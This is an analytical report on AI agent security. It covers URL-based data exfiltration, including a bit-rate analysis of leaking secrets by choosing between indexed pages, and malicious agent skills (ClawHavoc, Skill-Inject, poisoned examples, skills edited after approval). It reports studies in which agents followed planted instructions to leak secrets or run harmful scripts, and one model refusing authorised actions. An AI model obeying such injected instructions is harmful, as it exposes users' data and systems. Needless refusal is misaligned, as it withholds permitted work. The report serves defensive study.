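OpenAI described its current approach on 28 January 2026. The company has a crawler, a program that discovers public web pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent can load it. If it hasn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the address may include information from the conversation.

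The reasoning is that an address already public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Even if an attacker gets a whole website into the index, they can't receive an email's title through an address, because the crawler has never recorded an address containing that title. Redirects and shared domains also become less useful to the attacker, since approval no longer extends to a whole site.

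OpenAI's rule is meant only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it fetches. OpenAI says the rule does not make a page trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement but warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about it or may not apply it in the features they build. The 2023 check had been missing from the iPhone and Mac apps.

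### How much can still leak

The rule controls what an address can contain, but an agent can still leak private data through its choice between permitted addresses. Suppose an attacker has two pages in the index and plants an instruction to open one if the user's company is planning job cuts and the other if it isn't. Neither address contains private data, but the attacker can check the log to see which page the agent opened and infer whether cuts are planned.

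This leak has a simple upper limit. A choice among *N* pages can distinguish *N* possibilities, so it carries log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. If the agent makes *k* requests, and the attacker knows their order, there are *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible sequences. To convey a secret with *M* possible values, the attacker therefore needs

*N*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ *M*, or *k* ≥ log<sub>2</sub> *M* / log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

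A six-digit code has a million possible values, which is just under 20 bits. With ten pages to choose from, each request carries 3.3 bits, so sending the code takes six requests, one per digit. With a thousand pages, each request carries almost 10 bits, so it takes two. The table applies the same formula to longer secrets, assuming the agent makes no mistakes and does not compress the text.

| Pages the attacker has in the index | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a random 20-character key (letters in both cases and digits) | Requests for a message of 1,000 lower-case letters and spaces |
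|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 36 | 1,432 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 24 | 920 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 12 | 478 |

The rule thus slows the theft of a mailbox but leaves short secrets exposed, such as login codes, passwords and the answer to a yes-or-no question. Attackers can easily get the indexed pages they need. Rehberger points out that an ordinary blog of some size probably has 36 already, and that an attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands. The planted instruction would have to list what each page stands for, and a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

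Caching and ordering also hinder the attacker. A browser keeps copies of what it has recently loaded, so a repeated letter may produce only one request. Requests may also arrive out of order. As a defense, Rehberger proposes that the software could store each response for a few minutes, so that a second visit doesn't reach the attacker's server, or forbid an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

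A ban on repeat visits would be most effective against an attacker with few pages. With ten pages and no repeats, six requests allow only 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200 sequences, too few for a million codes, so the attacker needs eight requests. If the order of the requests is also lost, ten pages allow at most 1,024 combinations per session, so the session can't convey the code. But with 1,000 pages, two requests still allow 999,000 sequences, even without repeats. An attacker can also get around both the ban and the loss of order as Babo did, by giving each position in the code its own pages; 60 pages are enough for a six-digit code.

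Limiting the number of requests restricts the total data sent more directly, since *k* requests can carry no more than *k* log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. In 2023, Rehberger suggested allowing only a handful of images per reply, which would inconvenience users little. The same limit on pages would severely hamper a research agent, which needs to open many.

Anthropic's assistant Claude also leaked data letter by letter, under a different rule about exact addresses. As Willison (2026) explains, Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had entered, addresses that Claude's search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links by building a site on which each page linked to further pages, one per letter. He told Claude to find its user's profile by following the letters of the user's name. Requests to his server revealed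 the user's name, home city and employer. The attack would have been harder against OpenAI's index, because a crawler would have had to record the site's pages before an agent could open them automatically. Anthropic fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links on the pages it fetches.

OpenAI offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which became available on free and paid personal accounts in June 2026 (Willison, 2026). It limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live browsing request then leaves the company's network, so an attacker has no log showing which page the agent chose. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date, and Deep Research and agent mode do not work. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents all leaks, since connected apps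 may still offer a route, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex.

### Measuring silent leaks

*Silent Egress* measured how often a small agent leaks data through web requests, and which defences stop it. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran all the tests on their own machines with a single open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the context window, which already contained a secret, such as an access key. A planted instruction on the page told the agent to send the secret to the researchers' server.

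The researchers varied where the instruction appeared (in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction called for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent), at least one request reached the researchers' server. The agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak in 95 percent of these runs, so a safety check of the answers alone would have missed nearly all the leaks. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. When the agent was to send the secret whole, 238 of 240 runs leaked, and the position of the instruction made little difference.

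Splitting the secret into four pieces made the attack less reliable but made each request look less suspicious. At least one request was made in 185 of 240 runs, though all four pieces did not necessarily arrive. The share of runs with recognisable secret data in the first request fell from 97 to 26 percent. The study also reports that only 16 percent of the split runs had such data anywhere in the first three requests. That can't be right under the study's own definition, because the first three requests include the first one. The figures for split secrets need checking before anyone relies on them.

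To compare defences, the researchers used the easiest version of the attack, with the instruction in the main text and the secret in one request. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the prompt: treat web content as data, never as commands | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
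| Rule and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings in the address | 0% | 0% |

Defences written into the prompt work only if the model obeys them. Tagging outside text did not help on its own here, although Reddy and Gujral recommend it as one defence against attacks like EchoLeak. The gap between 67 and 57 percent is three runs out of 30 and could easily be chance. The list of permitted domains worked even though the agent tried to leak the secret every time, because ordinary software blocked the request after the model made it.

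The test was easy for the network defences, however. The list of four domains included neither the attacker's nor a shared service that could pass the request on, as one did in EchoLeak. The block on suspicious addresses rejected any path containing certain words, and the attack addresses printed in the paper contain one of them. The results for the two filters are puzzling because a filter that inspects outgoing requests should not change how often the model attempts one, yet attempts fell to 23 percent with one filter and to zero with the other. The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking strings when monitoring is active, but the setup it describes gives the model no obvious way to detect the monitoring.

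The researchers also made conditions favourable to the attacker by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model almost no standing instructions. The 88 percent is therefore not an estimate for commercial assistants, which they did not test. They argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better. That is possible, but Ye and colleagues found that most of the models they tested rarely obeyed an ordinary planted command.

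*The Framing Gap* (2026), a later study of similar attacks, found that the effectiveness of a rule in the prompt can depend heavily on its wording. A confidentiality rule that forbade disclosure "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9 percent to zero. With a version that listed specific behaviours but omitted that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8 percent. In tests on the ChatGPT product, none of the 48 valid trials leaked, although the model leaked in up to 100 percent of trials when the researchers reached it through OpenAI's programming interface. Protections in the software around the model, such as the index rule, could explain the difference, but the researchers could not see inside the product and do not claim to know the cause.

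## What can an installed skill make an agent do?

In an attack through a link, the agent acts on text that its user never meant it to follow. A skill is different because the user installs it on purpose. Someone who installs a skill for making presentations wants the agent to follow the skill's instructions for making them, and a harmful line in the same file reaches the agent as part of those instructions.

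### What a skill contains and when the agent reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard for the format, requires only one file in a skill's folder, called SKILL.md. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and other resources. Anthropic and Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, describe how an agent loads a skill in stages, which saves space in the context window:

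1. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt. Both come from the top of SKILL.md, and the description explains what the skill is for.
2. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, which contains the instructions. The model decides whether a skill applies, so the user doesn't have to name it.
3. If the instructions point to other files in the folder, the agent opens them as needed.
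4. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, sometimes without reading the code first.

The description is therefore in the system prompt during every task, including tasks unrelated to the skill. Descriptions of tools from MCP servers reach the model in a similar way.

A skill has no permissions of its own. When its text or scripts lead to an action, the agent carries out that action with its own full permissions. According to the security vendor Snyk (2026), an OpenClaw agent can run commands on the user's computer, change files, read stored passwords and keys, send messages through email or Slack, and write to a memory that lasts between sessions. Such an agent already has private data and a way to send it out, so the skill only has to supply untrusted content, the remaining item on Willison's list.

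In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, and nobody reviewed it first.

### Why "obey instructions, ignore data" fails

Many defences against prompt injection, such as the rotation that Zverev and colleagues tested, try to make the model obey the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in data. Schmotz and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't help with a skill, because the whole file consists of instructions. The skill is useless if the software marks the file as data, because the agent ignores it, but if the software marks it as instructions, the agent also follows the harmful line.

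It is often impossible to tell from the wording of a line in a skill whether it is harmful. In one of the study's examples, a skill for editing presentations gives ordinary design advice but also tells the agent to back up each changed file to a central server. This is a sensible precaution if the user's company runs the server, but if a stranger runs it, the agent hands over every presentation it edits. A model reading the file can't tell which is the case, because the file doesn't establish who runs the server.

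Siu and colleagues' definition of an injection has the same problem. A user who installs a skill has arguably approved its source, so whether an action counts as an injection depends on whether it serves the user's objective, which nobody can compute exactly.

Users can read a skill before installing it, but few do so thoroughly. The longest skill Schmotz and colleagues used has about 253,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel.

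### Three routes to harm

A skill's text can persuade a person to run a harmful program even if the agent does nothing. The same trick would work in any software manual.

The text can also direct the agent, which then uses its own permissions to do what the skill's author wants. This is prompt injection.

The harm can also be in the skill's scripts. The agent uses the skill as intended, but the code does something harmful as well. The harmful part may never enter the model's context, so this is closer to ordinary malware.

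These routes can overlap. An agent that can run commands may read an installation step written for a person and carry it out itself.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi, a company that sells software for controlling what employees install, judged 341 of the skills malicious and attributed 335 to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding.

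The attackers disguised their skills as tools people were likely to search for. Koi lists 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket, 28 automatic updaters and 17 connections to Google's office apps. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub, to catch people who mistyped it. (Koi's category figures add up to slightly more than 335, so they are approximate.) Later in February, Koi found malicious skills posing as security scanners.

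The malicious skills had professional-looking documentation. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, from the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, describes manuals of 500 to 700 lines, which the attackers probably generated with AI. In a section on prerequisites, the attackers claimed that the skill needed a helper program, which was actually malware. They instructed Windows users to download and run it, and Mac users to paste a command into their terminal. Antiy CERT suggests that the trick worked on technically skilled people because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools running.

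On Macs, the malware was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, documents, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

Three of the six skills outside the main campaign also used a fake installation step, bringing the total to 338 of the 341. The other three had harmful code in the bundle. Two were Polymarket tools with search functions that appeared to work but also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The third was a weather tool that copied the file where OpenClaw stored its keys for paid AI services and sent it to an outside address.

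Koi and Antiy CERT describe a person following the fake installation step, while Snyk describes similar steps as instructions to the agent. Both could have happened, but none of the three says how often an agent ran the malware itself. ClawHavoc is therefore strong evidence that criminals use skill registries to distribute malware, but much weaker evidence that they hijacked agents on a large scale.

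Snyk reports that 91 percent of the malicious skills it confirmed contained prompt injection, but it uses the term for any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose. Its sample scan applies the label to a fake Mac prerequisite, an instruction that a person could just as well have followed. The figure therefore doesn't show how many skills targeted the agent.

### Why the ClawHavoc counts differ

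Published accounts put the number of malicious skills at 341, 824 or 1,184. The 1,184 figure is older than the 824 figure, so the numbers are not successive updates in that order.

Koi reported 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and raised its count to 824 on 16 February. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share fell from 11.9 percent to just under 7.7 percent. The later count also includes about 25 new categories of attack.

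Antiy CERT's figure of 1,184 dates from 5 February and covers ClawHub's historical repository, so it includes packages the registry had already removed. According to Antiy CERT's timeline, the mass uploads began on 31 January with 386 skills, after only a handful in the preceding days. If the timeline is complete, nearly 800 more appeared by 5 February, mostly too late for Koi's first audit. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two counts, although only a comparison of the lists could confirm it. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills that remained after the clean-up would give a meaningless share, because most of the 1,184 were no longer among them.

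All three figures count listings, many of which were near copies with a random suffix in the name. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT counted. The figures are also poor evidence of how many victims there were. Antiy CERT found 60 packages from one uploader still online, with 14,285 downloads in total, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the fake prerequisite.

### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

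Surveys of skill registries report very different rates partly because some count vulnerable skills, while others count suspicious or malicious ones. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a password left in its text. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that a scanner looks for, such as a download from an unknown site. A skill counts as malicious when someone has confirmed that it was built to do harm.

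Snyk's ToxicSkills audit covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh, as of 5 February 2026. Its scanner found at least one security flaw of any severity in 1,467 skills and at least one critical flaw in 534. Human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. In its headline, Snyk nevertheless reports "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36 percent of skills. The detailed results support neither claim, because 1,467 is the number of skills with any flaw, and the scanner flagged prompt injection in only 2.6 percent of ClawHub skills.

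The scanner's most common finding on ClawHub, at 17.7 percent, was that a skill fetches content from third parties. Fetching content is often the purpose of the skill, and its author may have done nothing wrong, but the agent may then read an instruction that someone planted in that content. A total that includes such skills can reasonably measure exposure to attack, but it is not a count of attacks.

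The count of 76 malicious skills is better read as a minimum because Snyk's reviewers examined hundreds of skills, not all 3,984. However, Snyk counted a malicious skill again if its author republished it under a new name, which could inflate the total.

Academic surveys cover more skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) checked 31,132 skills from two marketplaces for vulnerabilities. Its researchers collected the skills in December 2025, before ClawHavoc, and excluded another 7,353 whose code had been deleted, or 17.3 percent of those they first found. They acknowledge that platforms and users are especially likely to remove malicious skills, so the sample may look safer than the marketplaces were.

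*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked for deliberately malicious skills instead. It processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent. It also counted 632 "vulnerabilities" in those 157 skills, about four each, but it uses the word for the attackers' techniques, not for honest mistakes.

| Who counted | Skills checked | What the number means | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
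| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's history, including removed packages | Malicious | 1,184 | No total given |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | At least one flaw of any severity | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
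| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 | Just under 7.7% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

Koi's 11.9 percent comes from one registry during an attack by a few prolific accounts, while the 0.16 percent comes from a much larger collection. Neither is a general probability that a skill is malicious, and a user's risk also depends on which skills they install.

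A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that surveys should measure a skill's intent and its capabilities separately. It cites Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of 473 popular skills have some configuration in which they carry out a malicious action. An attacker would have to find that configuration, so the result doesn't mean most popular skills are dangerous as installed.

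### Skills that direct the agent

Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two still used ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite, with different malware. Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's software among its own products, so Unit 42's work is not an independent check on Koi's.

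Two other skills made money through the agent's ordinary behaviour. One offered advice on overseas banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Its instructions had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and always use the referral links on the list. The user received what looked like expert advice. The publisher could earn a commission and could change the list after installation.

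The other skill recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. The agents pooled their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, and the operator bought a new token at its lowest price before allocating any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 does not report how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

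ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The two schemes show that criminals write skills to direct agents, but not how often an agent obeys.

### What Skill-Inject measured

Schmotz and colleagues, one of whom works at Snyk, built Skill-Inject, published in February 2026, to test whether coding agents would follow harmful instructions in skills. They added such instructions to 23 skills for jobs such as editing documents, training machine-learning models and handling payments. They then gave agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ordinary tasks that called for these skills. Each agent worked in an isolated container with the files it needed. A separate language model judged from the files and command history whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attack.

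Some of the added instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files or encrypting them and sending the password to the attacker. Whether others were harmful depended on context, as with the backup to a central server. For these, the researchers also tested two policies in the agent's standing instructions. The agent was supposed to carry out the action under a legitimising policy, which described it as authorised, and refuse under a warning policy, which described it as against the rules.

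An agent that understood authorisation perfectly would therefore act in every case under the first policy and in none under the second. The table's last column shows how far each model's behaviour moved in that direction.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Warning policy | Legitimising policy | Difference between policies, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 29.5 |
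| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 28.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 15.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | −5.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 9.3 |

No model came close to a difference of 100 points. Gemini 3 Flash usually carried out authorised actions, but it also carried out more than half of the forbidden ones. Opus 4.5 refused most forbidden actions, but also nearly all authorised ones. In one run, it completed the user's task but refused the backup step, describing the policy authorising that step as malicious text designed to look authoritative. This suspicion was partly justified, because the policy was worded much like an attack, and Schmotz and colleagues say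 they did not try to make it look innocuous. The model also had no independent way to check who had written the policy.

A low attack rate can also reflect limited ability, because an agent that struggles to follow a skill's legitimate instructions may also fail to follow the harmful ones. Without a policy, Haiku 4.5 completed 65 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 96 percent for Opus 4.5.

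The study's text gives a success rate of 41 to 79 percent for context-dependent attacks without a policy, but its detailed results for the same condition range from 8.6 to 67.6 percent. The table above uses the detailed results. The models tested were current in early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Adding a harmful sentence to the skill's description as well as its main instructions raised the average attack success rate across three models from 38.7 to 52.8 percent. With a warning policy in place, the rate rose from 26.1 to 43.7 percent. This is plausible because the agent has the description in its system prompt before it begins the task.

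Moving the harmful action into a script also helped the attacker. Context-dependent attacks succeeded 71.8 percent of the time through a script and 53.8 percent through plain text. For plainly harmful actions, the rates were 62.8 and 53.7 percent. The agent often ran the script without checking it.

### Harm hidden in documentation examples

A skill can mislead an agent without giving it a harmful command. Programming skills often include sample code and configuration files, which coding agents tend to use as templates. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, placed harmful logic in such examples. When a user asked for a related task, the agent could write code based on the example, including the harmful logic, and then run it. This combines two of the routes above, because the attacker supplies only documentation and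 the agent writes the harmful program.

Qu and colleagues generated 1,070 skills of this kind and tested them in eight combinations of model and agent software. The attack got past the safeguards in 11.6 to 33.5 percent of cases, depending on the combination. In the best-defended combination, explicit harmful instructions never succeeded. Because a harmful example contains no command, an agent trained to refuse suspicious commands can still copy it.

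Removing the protections around the model increased one model's rate of harmful execution more than elevenfold but left another's almost unchanged. Automated analysis of the skills caught 90.7 percent of the attacks, and 2.5 percent got past both this analysis and the model's own training.

The researchers assumed that the user's agent had already loaded the harmful skill, so the rates don't reflect how hard it is to get someone to install it. They reported their findings to the agents' makers, which led to four confirmed vulnerabilities and two fixes.

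### Skills learned from the agent's own experience

Some experimental agents write their own skills. They keep records of successful tasks, and a model turns recurring methods into instructions for later use. This avoids relying on skills from unknown authors, but an attacker may still be able to influence what the agent learns.

Suppose an agent cleans survey data by deleting duplicate rows, which is correct because each person answered once. After several such tasks succeed, it writes a skill that recommends deleting duplicates but doesn't mention surveys. It later applies the skill to a shop's sales records and deletes real sales, because two identical rows can be separate purchases. The skill was based only on successful tasks, and none of its instructions look hostile.

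*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this kind of overgeneralisation. The attacker chooses genuine successes in which a particular habit was appropriate, and attaches notes that credit the habit for the result. The successes come from different kinds of task, so the habit looks generally useful. The software that writes the skill keeps the habit but drops the conditions under which it was right.

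Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of tasks with two systems for writing skills, using 15 experiences each time. Their headline success rate of 95.71 percent is the highest of the six results. The others were 73.68, 71.05, 36.64, 30.56 and 17.86 percent. In the test with the highest rate, the agent had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, and its accuracy fell from 78.57 to 3.81 percent. Guessing would have got about half right, so the skill was systematically leading the agent to wrong answers.

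The attack requires unusual access, because the attacker must be able to choose which experiences the agent learns from and attach notes to them. They can't alter the records or edit the finished skill. The main tests used a single model, and the damage was wrong answers rather than stolen data. If an agent learns only from its own user's work, an outsider would first need a way into that process. The attack is more realistic where many people contribute experiences to a shared collection.

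## Can a skill be checked before it is trusted?

A registry can check a skill before listing it, and a user or employer can check it again before installing it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64,000 skills on ClawHub alone, which is too many to check by hand, so most checks are automatic. These checks catch a lot of known malware but are less reliable for skills whose harm depends on context. They also don't cover anything that changes after the check.

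### What each kind of check can see

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. They are fast but find only the patterns on their list. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that combines such rules with statistics and a trace of how data moves through the code. In small samples, it caught 93 percent of the 28 skills that sent data out, 42 percent of the 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 skills that destroyed files. It missed the destructive skills because their delete commands looked like those in a legitimate clean-up script.

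Chen and colleagues also ran the scanner on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75 percent. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which need dangerous-looking code to work.

A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. It may notice, for example, that a weather tool has no reason to copy a file of stored keys. But it can't determine from the files who runs an outside server, and it may also flag harmless skills, since many of them install software or ask for a login key.

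A skill can be tested in a trial run, where an agent uses it in a sandbox while other software records what happens. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a commercial sandbox, SandyClaw, that logs the model's actions, network requests and file changes. A trial run can reveal harm that is hard to recognise in the skill's files, but only if the harm occurs during the run.

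Publisher reputation is evidence from outside the skill, such as the account's age, its other skills, and its downloads or stars. It is most useful against mass uploads. Of 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 569 came from two accounts. It is less useful against an attacker who gets a skill accepted into a respected collection.

### How accurate the scanners are

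Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, and the researchers kept only those that passed a sandbox test. A skill with a prompt injection passed even if the agent noticed the planted instruction and refused it, so some of these skills might not work in practice. The table shows six of the configurations.

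| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
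| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many scanning engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

The scanners that use a language model caught far more but also raised many more false alarms. VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills, because the harmless skills tested were popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

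Most scanners did worse on attacks written only in ordinary language. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99 percent of attacks involving code, but 74.8 percent of prompt injections. According to the study's abstract, the strongest scanner collapses on prompt injection, but in the detailed results that scanner, Sentry's, caught 97.6 percent of them.

Testing only on real malicious skills would have produced a very different ranking. VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent of the 703 real ones, because 609 of them delivered malware and it recognised 99.3 percent of those. It caught three of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. A scanner can therefore do well against the last big campaign and still miss most attacks of another kind.

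### ClawHub's screening since February 2026

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub let users report suspicious skills and began sending uploads to VirusTotal, which Google owns. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process:

1. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill, a short code derived from its contents, and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database.
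2. If there is no match, it uploads the skill for analysis by Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature built on Google's Gemini model.
3. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
4. It scans every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw's maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and warned that a well-hidden prompt injection could get through. ClawHub adopted a second scanner, ClawScan, and announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help with screening.

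The five unblocked skills that Unit 42 found between February and May show some of what VirusTotal and ClawScan missed. Two of them reused ClawHavoc's fake installation step, and ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third was built so that scanners would not examine all of it. The security company JFrog reported that skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May, with a clean verdict from VirusTotal.

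The referral-link skill and the cryptocurrency scheme contained little that a malware scanner could detect, because they relied on the agent's ordinary recommendations and payments.

The screening's failure rate can't be calculated from these five skills, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many the screening had blocked. Other searches have also found malicious skills since the change. Tencent reported some in April after scanning more than 50,000 skills on ClawHub. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on 35,878 submitted skills.

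### How a description gets a skill chosen

An attacker also needs people or agents to find and choose the skill. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 ClawHub skills and changed only the text of SKILL.md. When they added a short phrase chosen to match a search, the skill reached the top ten results in 80 percent of cases. It was competing with about 20 others, so a random order would have put it there about half the time.

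ClawHub's own ranking also favours skills with more downloads. Under a formula modelled on it, altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74 percent of cases. Those with no downloads beat newly published skills in 94 percent of comparisons at launch, but in only 40 percent an hour later.

A skill's description also affected which skill agents chose. When two skills did the same thing, agents picked the one with the reworded description in 77.6 percent of trials, averaged over four models. In a replica of ClawHub's screening, some malicious skills avoided a blocking verdict after the researchers changed only the skills' text. A high search position or an agent's preference is weak evidence of quality because the publisher writes the text that influences both.

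### When content changes after approval

A scanner's correct verdict on a skill can become wrong within a week. On 22 June 2026, the security company AIR reported an experiment with a skill for designing web pages. The skill contained no harmful code. It directed the agent to a design tool's online documentation, described that documentation as authoritative, and had the agent handle any installation without bothering the user. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that a competent author might write the same instructions for any new tool. But AIR, not the tool's maker, owned the documentation address, so AIR could rewrite the page at any time.

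AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it safe. AIR then changed the linked page. The Hacker News (2026) notes that GitHub stars and an open-source reputation gave users no warning either.

The new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Hoppe traced the skill's submission and review in GitHub's public records, which support the account of how it was accepted but do not confirm the number of agents. He found the file still available in September.

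TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied real skills under similar names on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. They left the copies harmless while installs accumulated, then edited them to instruct agents to collect login keys, database passwords and other credentials and send them out. Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August 2026, during trial runs of a large batch.

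Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports more than 1.7 million displayed installs for one family of these skills. This total doesn't measure the number of victims, because Vercel counts installs rather than people and the total combines the counts for related skills, several of which showed nearly 300,000 each. A person who installed five of them would add at least five to the total. An install also doesn't show that an agent used the skill after it turned harmful. Zenity Labs could not say how many people lost data. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it identified, but anyone who had installed one still has to delete their own copy.

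### Catching harm during a trial run

Disguised skills pass most install-time scanners, as Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, found. They built SkillDetonate to judge a skill by its behaviour in a trial run instead:

1. A coding agent uses the skill in a sandbox.
2. If the skill or the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as a store of login keys, the sandbox supplies a unique marker in place of the real contents.
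3. Software outside the agent tracks the marked data through files, programs and the model's own text.
4. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, the agent receives those too, so their effects also show up.
5. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data goes to an unapproved address. It also flags a skill that changes files outside permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source.

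Tracking the data mainly prevents false alarms about harmless skills, which may also have good reason to open a sensitive file or contact a server. Without the tracking, false alarms rose from 2 to 16 percent, while detection hardly changed.

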